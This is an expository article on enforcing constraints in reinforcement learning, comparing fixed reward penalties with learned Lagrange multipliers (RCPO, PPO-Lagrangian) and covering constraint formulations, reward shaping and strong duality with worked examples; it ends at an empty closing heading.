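# Lagrange multipliers and reward penalties for enforcing constraints in reinforcement learning

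## Constraints, costs and penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many tasks also have limits. For example, a car should rarely collide, a robot's motors should not wear out in a week, and a treatment plan should stay below a toxic dose. One way to build such a limit into training is a fixed penalty. The designer measures the unwanted behaviour as a cost, multiplies it by a coefficient chosen in advance, and subtracts the product from the reward. Another way is to use a Lagrange multiplier, a coefficient that changes during training. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and training raises the coefficient when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

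OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine never changes and trips pay well enough, driving recklessly can be the most profitable option. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

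A simulated robot can illustrate the quantities that both methods use. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move while limiting the strain on their motors. At each time step, the robot observes its state (the position and speed of its joints) and takes an action (the torque on each motor). The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state; in practice it is a neural network. The reward r_t is roughly how fast the robot moves forward at step t.

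The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. This sum usually includes a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a metre gained a hundred steps from now counts as much as 37 centimetres gained now. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return, J_R(π).

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards. By the Bellman equation, it equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, s′. A second network, the critic, can therefore learn values from single steps by moving its estimate for s towards r + γV(s′). Policy-gradient methods run the policy, compare the return that followed each action with the critic's estimate, and adjust the policy network's parameters to make the better actions more likely.

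### The constrained problem

Torque enters as a signal of its own. Let c_t be the torque at step t, as a percentage of the maximum, and let J_C(π) be the total or average cost of policy π. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. For the robots of Tessler and colleagues d was 25%. A policy that stays within the limit is feasible. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

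*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman showed that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, provided some feasible policy exists, but that this policy may have to choose actions at random. For example, suppose a robot has only two gaits, a slow one that uses 20% torque and a fast one that uses 30%, and the limit is 25%. The slow gait leaves part of the allowance unused and the fast gait exceeds it, but tossing a coin between them at the start of each episode uses exactly 25% on average.

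Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is a reason to keep the cost separate from the reward, because a cost limit can express that point directly and a weighted sum of the two cannot.

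### What the limit applies to

The inequality J_C(π) ≤ d is incomplete without a rule for combining the costs of single steps into J_C. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formulations. The table gives the main forms in this literature, where E is an expected value, P is a probability and T is the number of steps in an episode.

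| Form | Condition | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | Expected torque over an episode, with early steps counting most |
| Time average | E[(1/T) Σ c_t] ≤ d | Expected torque per step |
| Probability of failure | P(some s_t is a failure state) ≤ δ | The robot falls in at most a fraction δ of episodes |
| Per episode | P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1 | No episode uses more than its torque budget |
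| State-wise | c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every t | Torque never exceeds the limit |

A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the limit on time-averaged torque is 25%, and a robot averages 20% in nine episodes out of ten and 60% in the tenth, when it stumbles and struggles to recover. Its expected average is 24%, so the policy is feasible, but one episode in ten averages more than twice the limit. Even the 20% episodes may damage the motors. An episode with a hundred steps at full torque and nine hundred at 11% also averages about 20%, but it would destroy motors that burn out above 50%.

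The right form of constraint depends on how the harm occurs. Tessler and colleagues aimed to prolong motor life, and an average suits that aim because wear accumulates. Kushwaha and colleagues use torque as an example of a quantity to limit at every step, because exceeding an actuator's maximum even once can cause irreversible damage. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), which also uses simulated walking robots, limits the average torque over one sampled trajectory to 0.4. Read literally, that limit applies to each episode, not to an expectation over episodes.

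The choice between a discounted sum and a time average can determine whether a policy satisfies a constraint. A robot that stands still for 500 steps and then runs at full torque for another 500 has a time average of 50%, which exceeds a limit of 25%. With γ = 0.99, the second half carries less than 1% of the total weight, so the policy satisfies a discounted limit scaled to the same 25%. Researchers still like the discounted form because it has the same structure as the return, so it obeys the Bellman equation and a critic can learn it. A time average does not obey that recursion, so Tessler and colleagues trained the critic on a discounted cost while adjusting the multiplier according to the true average.

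A CMDP can approximate a limit on the probability of failure by assigning a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends in a failure state. The expected number of these steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one failure, so Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on the undiscounted count as a conservative approximation of the same limit on the probability. The approximation can be very conservative. A robot that falls in 1% of its episodes and then lies on the floor for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5, which is 50 times its probability of failure.

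When costs are discounted, keeping the expected cost below a limit no longer guarantees that the probability of failure is below it too. A robot that always falls, but only at step 500, and whose episode ends there, has a discounted cost of about 0.007 and so satisfies a limit of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are still not equivalent. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) notes that, for costs in general, a small expected cost can still come with a non-negligible probability of unsafe trajectories.

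State-wise limits apply at every time step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes them as h(x_t) ≤ 0, where the function h is zero or negative exactly in the safe region. However, a limit that applies at every step does not always apply in every state. One of Wachi and colleagues' formulations limits E[c(s_t, a_t)] at each step t, but this expectation averages over all the states the robot might occupy at that step.

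Wachi and colleagues show that a per-episode limit can be rewritten as a state-wise one using the remaining budget, which is d minus the costs so far (rescaled if there is discounting). As long as costs are never negative, an episode stays within its budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. This limit on each step tightens as costs accumulate. The same survey notes that requiring a constraint to hold with probability 1 usually lowers the reward the robot can achieve.

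### When the limit applies

Much of the literature sorts constraints into "hard" and "soft", but these terms are confusing. Kushwaha and colleagues use "hard" for limits that must hold at every step, but a few pages later they describe the CMDP formulation as treating costs as hard constraints, although it normally limits only an expectation. A stricter usage reserves "hard" for a limit that no visited state or episode may break, and "soft" for a requirement that the agent may violate but is penalized for violating. An expected-cost constraint fits neither term well, because the average cost must stay within the limit but any single episode may exceed it.

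It is clearer to ask separately whether the limit applies to the average, each episode or each state, and whether it applies during training or only once training has finished. The answers are independent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the learner executes, from the first episode to the last, to satisfy J_C ≤ d, but states explicitly that this does not bound the cost of each realised trajectory. The limit therefore applies throughout training, but only to the average cost. Conversely, a team might let a drone crash ten thousand times while training in simulation, then require that the finished policy never leave its altitude corridor.

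Textbook lists can blur the distinction between the type of constraint and the period when it applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, puts expected-cost, chance and state-wise constraints in the same table of common safety notions as "training-time safety" and "deployment safety". The last two specify when a constraint applies, and either can be combined with any of the first three.

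Safe exploration is the problem of staying within the limit during training. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous, so it will try some of them. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a robot arm that starts by moving at random on a factory floor can hit someone. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) aimed for a method in which every policy during learning would satisfy the constraints, which still applied to expected costs.

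Safe exploration has to be measured over the whole of training, not only by the cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 units of cost per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode met the limit. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Many benchmark studies still compare only the return and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes, so they do not show how much damage the agent did during training.

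According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that guarantee safety throughout training typically start from limits that must hold at each step with probability 1, while algorithms that limit cumulative costs usually aim for safety after convergence.

### Two meanings of reward shaping

Researchers use "reward shaping" for two practices with opposite purposes. In one, the designer adds extra rewards to help the agent learn the original task faster, but these rewards can change the task. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth forever, so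 it has no incentive to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, in which a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are harmless. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

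γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs. With discounting and a long enough episode, all that remains is −Φ(s_0), the potential of the starting state, which no action can alter. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For the bicycle, whatever a move forward gains, the move back takes away.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other addition can make the learned policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner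 without them whose initial estimates of action values already include the potential.

The other practice is to subtract a fixed penalty, replacing r with r − λc, in order to change which policy is best. Torque costs do not cancel along a path, so of two routes between the same two states, the one with more torque loses more reward. Tessler and colleagues mean this kind of penalty, with a constant λ, when they compare their method with "reward shaping", as do comparisons of reward shaping with Lagrange multipliers generally. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that a fixed penalty preserves the optimal policy. The same is true of most shaping rewards in robotics, where *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) finds that most successful applications have relied on direct shaping rewards that do not preserve the optimal policy.

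### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian puts the reward, the cost and the limit into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If J_C is a sum with the same discounting as J_R, then the best policy for a given λ is the one that ordinary reinforcement learning would find with the reward r − λc. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is best. A fixed penalty is therefore a Lagrangian with constant λ, and the limit d does not affect training in this case. With a learned multiplier, d matters because it determines when λ rises or falls.

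Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Strictly, λ is the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost, whether the total cost is above or below the limit. If the return is in metres and the cost in percentage points of torque, λ = 2 means that each extra point of torque has to add at least two metres to be worthwhile. Using one point less therefore counts as a gain of two metres even for a robot already below the limit.

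The cost that results from a given penalty coefficient depends on the task. The return-cost frontier plots the highest attainable return against the cost limit. It never falls as the limit rises, because every policy that was feasible before remains feasible. If the agent may also choose at random between policies, as with the coin toss above, the frontier is concave, meaning its slope never increases as the limit rises.

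If the best distance at an average torque of c percent is 20√c metres, a limit of 25% allows 100 metres. A penalised robot maximises 20√c − λc. It does best where the slope of the frontier, 10/√c metres per point of torque, equals λ, so it settles at c = (10/λ)². An error of a factor of two in the coefficient therefore changes the torque by a factor of four. A coefficient of 2 gives the intended 25% torque, while a coefficient of 1 gives 100%, and a coefficient of 4 gives about 6% and only 50 metres.

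If the same robot moves to easier ground, where the frontier is 30√c, the old penalty coefficient of 2 leads to 56% torque, more than double the 25% limit. The coefficient would have to rise to 3 to bring torque back to 25%, but the limit itself would not need to change. Tessler and colleagues found in their experiments that a coefficient that gave satisfactory behaviour in one domain could fail catastrophically in another.

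The slope also measures how much performance would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. At 25% on the original ground, allowing one more point of torque would add about two metres. If the best unconstrained policy already stays within the limit, loosening it has no benefit and the correct multiplier is zero. Research on such questions predates deep learning. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (1991) used linear programming to study how the optimal value and policy respond to changes in a problem's parameters.

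A cost limit therefore picks a point on the frontier by its position, while a fixed penalty picks one by its slope. If the frontier has a straight stretch with that slope, the penalty doesn't determine a single point. Designers usually know the position they want but rarely know the slope there, since that would require knowing the best policies before training has found them. Ray and colleagues likewise object that no one can check, before running the algorithm, which fixed penalty coefficient corresponds to a desired safety specification. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

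## How fixed penalties and learned multipliers change the policy update

A fixed penalty needs no new algorithm. The designer's code replaces the reward r with r − λc before the learner receives it. The critic's target becomes

r − λc + γV(s′),

and the policy-gradient step stays as it was. One critic is enough, because the reward and the cost have already merged into a single number. Since λ never changes, any algorithm that could run on the original task can run on this one unmodified.

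The designer has to choose λ, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare two constrained problems that are identical except that one multiplies every reward by a constant. The best policy is the same in both, but the correct λ grows by that constant. If a robot's reward is measured in metres and the correct λ is 2, switching to centimetres raises it to 200.

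The size of the return also changes during training, while a fixed λ does not. Suppose an untrained robot covers 1 metre in an episode and incurs 6 units of cost. With λ = 2.5 it scores 1 − 15 = −14, whereas standing still would score 0. It may therefore learn to stand still before it learns to walk, even if a trained robot's reward would far exceed the penalty. Tessler and colleagues warn that, with a large penalty, the agent may focus only on the constraint early in training and quickly settle into a poor local optimum.

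Designers usually find λ by search, and every candidate value requires a full training run. To map the return-cost frontiers of eight simulated tasks, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each (*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Each run took about 23 processor core-hours, so each task required about 5,750. A designer who wants only one point on the frontier can search with less compute.

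### RCPO line by line

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues introduced, keeps the penalised reward and adds a rule for moving λ. The designer supplies the cost signal, the limit d (α in their notation), a starting value for λ and three learning rates. Training then repeats five operations:

1. Run the current policy, recording the reward r_t, the cost c_t and the next state at each step.
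2. Compute the critic's target, r_t − λc_t + γV(s_{t+1}), using the current λ.
3. Move the critic towards the target by a gradient step on the squared error.
4. Move the actor, which is the policy network, towards actions with a higher penalised return.
5. Update the multiplier by λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is its learning rate.

The fifth line follows from the Lagrangian L, whose derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). The actor updates the policy to increase L, while the fifth line updates λ to decrease it, so λ rises when J_C exceeds d and falls when J_C is below d. The update keeps λ from going below zero because a negative λ would reward the robot for wasting torque.

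Without the fifth line, the algorithm uses a fixed penalty. At any instant, RCPO is reward shaping with the current λ, and the actor and critic updates are the same whether a designer or a formula chose that coefficient. RCPO differs only in that it measures the cost the policy incurs and compares it with a stated limit. But Tessler and colleagues allow for a maximum value λ_max, and if the policy still exceeds the limit once λ reaches λ_max, the robot trains under a fixed penalty of that size.

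The three learning rates create three timescales. The critic is meant to learn fastest, so that its estimates are accurate for the current policy and λ. The actor learns more slowly, so it can use those estimates. The multiplier changes slowest, because J_C is informative only after the policy has had time to respond to the current λ. If λ changes too soon, it keeps rising in response to a cost that the robot is already learning to reduce. The convergence proof formalizes this separation by requiring the step sizes to shrink over training, with the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the actor's tending to zero.

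The experiments followed this scheme only loosely. For the walking robots, Tessler and colleagues set the learning rates to 0.0003 for the actor, 0.00015 for the critic and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The critic's rate was half the actor's, the reverse of the order in the proof, although learning rates alone don't determine which of two networks with different losses settles first. They also decayed the multiplier's rate by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ to avoid oscillations. Even if the decay applied at all million training steps, it lowered the rate by only 0.1%, so the separation in timescales came from the multiplier's small, nearly constant learning rate.

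The multiplier for these robots started at 0, so training began with no penalty. Unlike a large fixed penalty, this gives a robot some time to learn to walk before torque is heavily penalized. But the advantage depends on a small η. The flailing robot above already exceeds a limit of 3 units, so with a large η its multiplier would climb to a discouraging level within a few episodes.

### Two measures of the same cost

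Tessler and colleagues call the discounted cost that trains the actor and critic a guiding penalty. The multiplier update instead uses sampled values of whatever quantity the designer wants to limit, such as average torque or the probability of a crash.

The guiding penalty allows RCPO to use a critic. Without a critic, the algorithm would have to wait for complete episodes and credit each action with everything that followed, a method known as Monte Carlo estimation. The resulting gradients are noisy because chance events late in an episode affect the credit given to early actions. A critic reduces that noise and lets the actor learn from short fragments. Updating the multiplier doesn't require a critic, because the update uses only the difference between the cost and the limit, which can be averaged over finished episodes. In the version of RCPO built on advantage actor-critic, a standard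 policy-gradient algorithm, the actor and critic learn from fragments of an episode, while a new measurement for the multiplier is available only when the episode ends.

If the two measures differ only in scale, λ adjusts to compensate. A robot that uses a steady 25% torque has an average of 25 and, with γ = 0.99, a discounted sum of about 2,500, so λ settles at a value about a hundred times smaller than it would if the actor's penalty were the average. Tessler and colleagues' other test, a simulated Mars rover, shows how λ can also make up for discounting. The rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and the constraint limits its probability of crashing. An action that leads to a crash 50 steps later receives only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the penalty. But the update to λ doesn't discount crashes, so if the rover still crashes too often, λ rises until even the discounted penalty is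 large enough to make the policy avoid such actions.

No value of λ can help if the discounted cost and the original constraint conflict, because minimising the discounted cost could then lead the actor to a policy that violates the constraint. The feasibility theorem for RCPO therefore assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint. For torque, an example is a robot that applies none, which minimises both the discounted sum and the average. Where the assumption fails, Tessler and colleagues suggest returning to Monte Carlo estimates of the original constraint, which are noisier and require more samples.

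### One episode in numbers

Suppose a robot's fast gait produces the following three-step episode, with rewards in metres and no discounting. The cost limit is 3 units per episode.

| Step | Reward | Cost | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | Penalised reward, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Under a fixed coefficient of 1, the fast gait's penalised return is 15 − 6 = 9. The robot also has a slow gait, which earns 3 metres and incurs a cost of 1 unit at every step, for a penalised return of 9 − 3 = 6. The fast gait's penalised return stays higher however long training lasts, even though its total cost is twice the limit.

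A learned multiplier that starts at 1 gives the same return of 9 before its first update. The measured cost is 6 and the limit is 3, so with η = 0.5 the update is

λ ← 1 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 2.5.

The same fast episode is now worth 15 − 2.5 × 6 = 0, and the slow one is worth 9 − 2.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the policy update begins to favour the slow gait. Once the robot has switched, its cost is exactly 3 and λ stays at 2.5. A real implementation would use the same arithmetic but average the cost over many episodes and take smaller steps.

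The two gaits have the same penalized reward at λ = 2, where 15 − 12 and 9 − 6 both equal 3. Any fixed coefficient above 2 would also have produced the slow gait here, but with a learned multiplier the designer had to know only the limit of 3, not the break-even coefficient of 2.

If the reward is measured in centimetres, the break-even multiplier rises to 200. The multiplier still starts at 1 and gains 1.5 per episode, because its update doesn't contain the reward. It therefore takes 133 episodes to pass the break-even value instead of one, and the robot exceeds the limit in all 133. Tessler and colleagues call RCPO "reward agnostic", meaning that it is invariant to the scale of the reward. This is true of the robot's final gait, but not of how long the robot takes to learn it. As Stooke and colleagues observe, the designer must scale the initial λ and its step size with the reward for training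 to follow the same course.

They tested this on a navigation task from Safety Gym by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The learning curves differed greatly, and in the run with the largest rewards λ was still rising when training ended. They corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. The two gradients then contribute equally to the policy update when λ = 1, whatever the units of reward and cost. With this correction, the three sets of curves nearly coincided. Spoor and colleagues applied the same correction in all their runs, smoothing the ratio with a moving average.

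### PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian as one of the baselines for Safety Gym, and it has since become a common reference method. It adds a learned multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and takes several gradient steps on it. These steps move the policy away from the one that collected the data, so the data become less reliable. PPO therefore clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With the clip range of 0.2 that Spoor and colleagues used, the objective stops increasing once a good action's probability has risen by 20% within one batch.

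The gradient steps depend on the advantage of each action, which is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted for that state. Implementations of PPO-Lagrangian typically train two critics, V_R for the reward and V_C for the cost. These give a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which the algorithm combines as

A = A_R − λA_C.

Suppose the robot in the worked episode currently chooses each gait half the time. At the start of an episode, the reward critic predicts 12 metres and the cost critic predicts 4.5 units. The fast gait then has A_R = 3 and A_C = 1.5. At λ = 1, its combined advantage is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so PPO makes the fast gait more likely. At λ = 2.5, its combined advantage is 3 − 3.75 = −0.75, so PPO makes it less likely. The slow gait's combined advantage is −1.5 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 2.5.

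If the critics were perfectly accurate, RCPO's single critic would give the same result as two separate critics, since the value of r − λc equals V_R − λV_C when both use the same discount. But a single learned critic becomes inaccurate when λ changes. Trained at λ = 1, it predicts 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 for the starting state. When λ jumps to 2.5, the correct value drops to 0.75, but the critic still predicts 7.5 until it has trained on enough new data. Relative to that outdated prediction, the fast gait has an advantage of −7.5 and the slow gait −6. Because both advantages are negative, PPO discourages whichever gait the robot tried. Two separate critics avoid this problem because neither the expected distance nor the expected cost depends on λ, so the algorithm can immediately recombine them with the new λ.

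A stale critic mainly adds noise to an update based on complete episodes, because an error that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average. It does more damage when the algorithm updates from partial episodes and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return, because the error then enters the target. The error in each state is the change in λ times the expected future cost, so the predictions are least accurate in states with the most danger ahead. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics because λ may change rapidly, while RCPO can use one as long as λ changes slowly. The second critic is another network to train and has its own errors.

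Like RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian usually uses one measure of cost to update the policy and another to update the multiplier, λ. For the policy update, Spoor and colleagues, for example, discounted both rewards and costs by a factor of 0.99 when estimating advantages. The update to λ uses the average total cost of an episode, which Ray and colleagues leave undiscounted. Because the limit applies to this total, the direction of the policy update is again an approximation.

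### Keeping the step size steady

A large λ makes the update itself large. With λ = 99, the cost gradient enters the update with 99 times its normal weight, and one step can change the network so much that it loses what it has learned. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole expression by 1 + λ:

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ limits the length of the step without changing the direction of the gradient or the best policy for a given λ. If u = λ/(1 + λ), the reward has weight 1 − u and the cost has weight u. At λ = 0 the reward has all the weight, at λ = 1 the two weights are equal, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90%. In the worked episode, λ = 2.5 gives the reward a weight of about 0.29 and the cost about 0.71. The slow gait's return falls from 1.5 to about 0.43 and the fast gait's stays at 0, so the slow gait still has the higher return.

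The rescaling also affects how fast the robot learns its task. At λ = 99 the reward gets only 1% of the weight, so progress towards the goal almost stops until the cost falls and λ comes down. Without rescaling, the reward would keep its full weight, but a cost term weighted 99 times as heavily would dominate the update. Stooke and colleagues used the rescaled form for both their own method and their ordinary Lagrangian baselines, which keeps the comparison fair.

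Implementations called PPO-Lagrangian can differ in how they apply clipping. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives code that clips the probability ratio in the reward term but not in the cost term, so clipping does not limit how far the cost term can push the policy within one batch. Stooke and colleagues clip the ratio in both terms. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* instead describes one combined advantage, divided by 1 + λ, which PPO can use in a single clipped objective.

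The order of the updates varies too. The explanatory text on OmniSafe's first page places the multiplier update after the policy updates, but the list of functions on the same page places it before them, as Stooke and colleagues do. When a batch shows excess cost, updating the multiplier λ first means the policy trains on that batch with the larger λ, while updating it last delays the larger λ until the next batch.

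The library's code also passes the multiplier's gradient to an optimiser, the routine that normally adjusts a network's weights, instead of applying η(J_C − d) directly. With an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, a cost 20 units over the limit would move λ about as far as a cost 2 units over, provided each excess had been steady for a while.

### From Borkar's actor-critic to current libraries

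Actor-critic algorithms with a slowly updated multiplier predate deep reinforcement learning. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed one for costs averaged over the long run, with a table of values in place of neural networks. His analysis relied on the theory of processes that run at several speeds and on the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. The theorem explains why the multiplier's update can be simple. A small change in λ also changes the best policy, but at an optimum a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on L. The derivative of the best achievable L with respect to λ is therefore −(J_C − d), which the algorithm can estimate by running the current policy and measuring its cost.

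Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, replaced the table with function approximation, which estimates values from features of a state. The method also allowed several constraints at once, each with its own cost, limit and multiplier, so the penalised reward becomes r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …. Tessler and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks and used the guiding penalty to handle constraints that a critic cannot learn directly.

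Researchers still use these methods. In a study from October 2025, revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with an initial λ of 1 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035. They compared it with CPPO-PID, OmniSafe's version of the method from Stooke and colleagues, which can also adjust λ in response to the current size and trend of the excess. They describe PPO as the most widely used algorithm for Lagrangian approaches.

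OmniSafe implements PPO-Lagrangian by attaching a multiplier object to its ordinary PPO class, and it applies the same method to five other algorithms. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* groups RCPO with the Lagrangian versions of PPO and of trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO, under the label "naive Lagrange". According to OmniSafe, a large initial λ or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to constraint violations. Learning the multiplier therefore replaces tuning a fixed penalty coefficient with tuning the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

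Agents with similar names may use different update rules. FSRL, another open-source library, describes its PPO-Lagrangian agent as using the rule of Stooke and colleagues, so its results are not directly comparable with those of OmniSafe's class of almost the same name. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for a third library, Safe Policy Optimization, lists options to normalise rewards and costs during training. Either option changes the units of λ, so a multiplier setting that works with normalisation may fail without it.

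## When a penalised reward has the same solution as the constrained problem

Even when a learned multiplier settles at some value by the end of training, using that value as a fixed penalty for the next agent can fail. A fixed penalty would be convenient because the agent could be trained with an ordinary algorithm. A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show how this approach can fail.

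In each episode the agent takes a single action. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. A policy is then just a number p, the probability of taking the risk, and both its expected return and its expected cost equal p. The best feasible policy takes the risk with probability 0.3 and earns 0.3 on average. The Lagrangian is

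L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ.

### Strong duality

For each λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. For a feasible policy, the term −λ(J_C − d) is zero or positive, so L is at least as high as the policy's return. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises D(λ).

In the example, D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ when λ is below 1 and 0.3λ when it is above. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, the return of the best feasible policy. Strong duality holds because the minimum of D equals the best feasible return. Any difference between these two values would be the duality gap.

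CMDPs have no duality gap in general, which is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the policy. For example, a robot crosses a stream in two jumps and earns 1 only if it makes both. If it stops before either jump, the episode ends with a return of 0. Always jumping earns 1 and never jumping earns 0, but jumping with probability one half each time earns only 0.25, which is less than their average of 0.5.

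The difficulty disappears if one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, set out this formulation, for which Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is a standard reference. The discounted state-action frequency, or occupancy measure, is

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The discounted return is the sum of d_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the cost has the same form. Both are linear in the frequencies. A set of non-negative frequencies belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state s,

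Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. This equation balances the time spent in a state against the starts there and the arrivals from other states. It is linear too, so the whole CMDP is a linear programme. Dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives back the policy.

For the robot at the stream, averaging the frequencies of "always jump" and "never jump" means making each of the two jumps in half of all episodes. The policy that does this makes the first jump with probability one half and, if it does, always makes the second. It earns 0.5, as it must if the return is linear in these frequencies.

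A linear programme with a finite optimum has no duality gap, so strong duality holds for any finite CMDP that has a feasible policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same for a general class of policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses their theorem to rule out non-convexity as the reason learning from weighted rewards falls short.

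### Strict feasibility

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues has a condition, as NeurIPS's published review of the paper (2019) points out. It assumes Slater's condition, under which some policy must keep its cost below the limit with room to spare. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, make the same assumption and use it to bound the multiplier. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is at least ξ below the limit, and let π* be the constrained optimum. By strong duality, the best multiplier λ* satisfies

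J_R(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ,

which rearranges to

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ.

In the one-state example, the policy that never takes the risk has a margin of 0.3 and a return of 0. The bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which equals the actual multiplier.

An algorithm can cap λ at this bound without excluding the solution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100, so a margin of 5 units of discounted cost guarantees that λ* is at most 20, while a margin of 0.05 guarantees only that it is at most 2,000. As Ding and colleagues note, a designer can check strict feasibility by solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem whose only objective is to minimise the cost.

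Without any margin, a finite multiplier may not exist. The torque frontier from the first section, 20√c metres at c percent torque, has a slope of 10/√c, which grows without bound as c approaches zero. With a limit of zero torque, the robot would therefore still use some torque under any finite penalty. If every policy exceeds the limit, the dual has no solution, because increasing λ always lowers D.

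### What duality leaves open for neural networks

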